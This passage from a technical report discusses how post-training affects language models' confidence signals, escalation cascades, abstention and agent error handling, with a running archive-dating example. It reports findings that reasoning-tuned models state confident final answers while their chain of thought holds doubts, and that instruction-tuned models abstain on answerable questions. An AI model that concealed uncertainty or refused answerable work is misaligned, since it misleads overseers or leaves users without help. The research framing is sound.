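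Repeated sampling can use more compute than it saves. The larger model in the GSM8K test was about 12 times the size of the smaller one, so Pishehvar and colleagues counted each of its answers as 12 units of compute. Ten small-model answers plus the necessary escalations used 16.7 units per question, more than using the large model for every question. Five answers brought this down to 11.6 with almost the same AUROC. Sharpening would make that saving harder to achieve. In the earlier example, a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement about the mill required 91 samples, which would use more than seven times as much compute as asking the larger model.

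### Comparisons before and after post-training

None of these escalation results compares a model before and after post-training, so we can't tell from them whether sharpening makes the signals worse. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for reinforcement learning. They trained three models with GRPO, rewarding only right answers, and tested them on three sets of factual questions. Training often weakened the models' own confidence signals. But a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations, could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before training, once they refitted it to the trained model.

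On balance, the training helped automated systems that decide when to trust an answer. At equal coverage, it lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, mainly because the models gave better answers. The study is weaker evidence about post-training as a whole, since its starting models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

Liu compared base and post-trained models only on how often a model's answers to the same question agreed. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the post-trained version. With the Tülu 3 recipe, the share rose only from 0% to 0.5%. Agreement can't rank these unanimous questions, but in a larger test of a post-trained model, token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 on such questions.

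The size of the increase for Qwen depends on a crude method of grouping answers. Liu counted two answers as the same if they shared enough pairs of neighboring characters, so two sentences that differed only in the bridge's date would probably count as one answer. On a subset of 50 questions, raising the reply limit from 40 to 100 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 10%.

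A system can also let the model decide when to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that have no definite answer, such as ones that leave out a necessary fact. Post-training in the Tülu 3 series made the model abstain on more of these questions overall, but the RLVR stage reduced the number. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often gave a definite answer even when their chain of thought contained doubts, so software that saw only the final answer would miss those doubts.

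A model can abstain too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning made the smaller Gemma models more accurate but also more likely to abstain on answerable questions.

### Early mistakes in long tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine. Suppose an agent prepares the whole leaflet. It decides that the bridge opened in 1887, looks up who was mayor that year, and writes that he led the opening ceremony. If the bridge actually opened in 1878, the first mistake makes the later steps wrong, even though the agent correctly found the mayor of 1887. A threshold could save the most work by stopping the error at the first step, but a sharpened model may give 1887 a score far above the threshold.

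Lin and colleagues see early, confident, irreversible errors as the main problem with agents. They also show that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right. The agent completes all ten correctly about 60% of the time if errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if no two ever occur together.

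In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks.

Uncertainty also helps an agent decide when to use a tool. Yona and colleagues argue that without it, agents search too often or too rarely and can't weigh what they find against what they already believe. If an agent is almost certain that the date is 1887, its uncertainty gives it no reason to look the date up. A developer could avoid relying on the agent's uncertainty by making it look up every date, but many of those searches would be unnecessary.

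Shaikh's system lets a small model hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. It learns from labelled examples to estimate the chance of success from signals such as token entropy. In a test on programming tasks, this worked better at the same cost than waiting for the finished answer. Shaikh identifies confident errors as the main limit on the method, because they don't trigger a handover.

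### Errors that reviewers never see

The archivists see only the questions that the software passes on. Before the update, they received 34 of every 100 questions. Now they receive fewer than one, and the number of wrong dates published has doubled. Their workload would also have shrunk if the model had become more reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) makes the related point that the share of cases a system passes on can't show whether the system is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to those cases.

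Software can read internal signals and learn from the outcomes of thousands of cases, which gives it an advantage over a chat user. The refitted probes and thresholds show that these abilities can offset much of the disruption from an update. In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a weaker model notes on problems that a stronger model had already solved, which reduced calls to the stronger model by up to 48%. But the notes came from the stronger model without human review, so the weaker model could also pick up the stronger model's mistakes.

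Both advantages depend on how the company has set up its system. Probes need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models rarely give. Many newer commercial models also no longer return log probabilities. Learning from outcomes requires someone to find the right answers. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade adjusts its thresholds during use, but it receives the right answer only for cases it passes to a human expert. If it confidently accepts a wrong answer, that error never enters its data. An update that made it accept almost everything would also cut off most of its feedback.

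The archive could avoid this by also sending the archivists a random sample of published answers. With 200 checks, though, the measured error rate would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so they could easily miss a rise from 16% to 20%.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running such systems, suggests an easier first step, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. After an update, an engineer runs the old and new versions on the same questions and counts how often the decision to answer, abstain or pass the case on has changed. In the archive's example, the decision would change for 34% of the questions, nearly all of them newly accepted. The archivists could then check a sample of the newly accepted dates. About 28% of these would be wrong, so checking 100 would probably be enough to show that the update had not made them safe to publish.
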